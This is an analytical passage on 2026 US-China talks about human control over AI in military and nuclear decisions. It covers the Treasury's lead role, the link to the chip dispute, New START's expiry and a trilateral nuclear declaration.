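Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, and the AI talks came to him along with trade. This gives some support to Robert Keohane's version of the institutional explanation. The trade consultations were a standing forum in which officials already knew each other, so adding AI to the agenda took little effort. Sullivan and Wang Yi had a similar channel before Lima. Progress on AI stopped when that channel closed with the change of administration, and resumed once another pair of officials had built a working relationship.

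The same facts give much less support to the idea that experts drive cooperation. Neither Bessent nor He specializes in nuclear command or AI, and the two governments have not published the definition of human control that the American and Chinese experts had asked for that September. In the spring, industry insiders advised the administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, modeled on the pact on nuclear command, but in November Bessent announced nearly the opposite, a very broad principle that addressed no specific risk.

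Having the Treasury lead the AI talks also ties them more closely to the chip dispute. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on chips, although the Commerce Department issued it. Chinese officials, who had already linked the two subjects in Geneva, can now complain about both to the same man, and a quarrel over chips could end the safety talks.

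In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to the Chinese readout reported by CBS News. That channel may matter more for nuclear command than the SI channel, because an incident involving a missile-warning network would not naturally go to a finance ministry. If an AI system disabled a satellite relay, officers would have to choose between the two channels, and there is no public sign that anyone has told them which to use.

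The administration has been careful to keep all this between two governments, where no majority can outvote Washington. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue on super intelligence "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is consistent with 2025, when the United States voted at the United Nations against texts on military AI that other governments could revisit each year.

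### After New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American worries that the U.S. arsenal would be too small once China finished its build-up. American officials want any replacement to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

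The AI talks revived three months after the expiry. If cooperation depended on nuclear institutions in general, the expiry should have made a promise about nuclear command less likely. One explanation, from Perry World House, is that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation that nuclear arms control has lost, so measures to reduce nuclear risk can "piggyback" on it. Governments that cannot agree on warhead numbers may turn to AI because talks on AI have no history of failed treaties and would not require China to accept an inferior position.

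The argument is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. New START never included China, and American and Russian inspections had stopped in 2020, so the treaty's expiry did not close any forum that Washington and Beijing were using. The expiry removed the last limit on the forces that China worries about, which could have made China more eager to talk or more determined to build up its own arsenal. According to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent also reported a "very robust discussion" in Shenzhen about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but he announced no agreement on it.

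On the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. The three governments published versions of the declaration that differed mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

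The declaration also covers oil products, reform of the United Nations and the immunity of state officials from international courts, but not AI. This omission is hard to explain if states promise whatever requires little of them. The United States and China had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the declaration was not binding. Russia had made no comparable commitment, but its report to the 2026 treaty conference gave human judgment a "decisive role", so a general sentence on human control would have required little of it. Russia had objected to such language in other forums because nobody had defined the terms, and it may have done so again. Or nobody may have proposed the sentence, because the officials who had spent the autumn discussing AI were from the Treasury and had come to Shenzhen to talk about trade.
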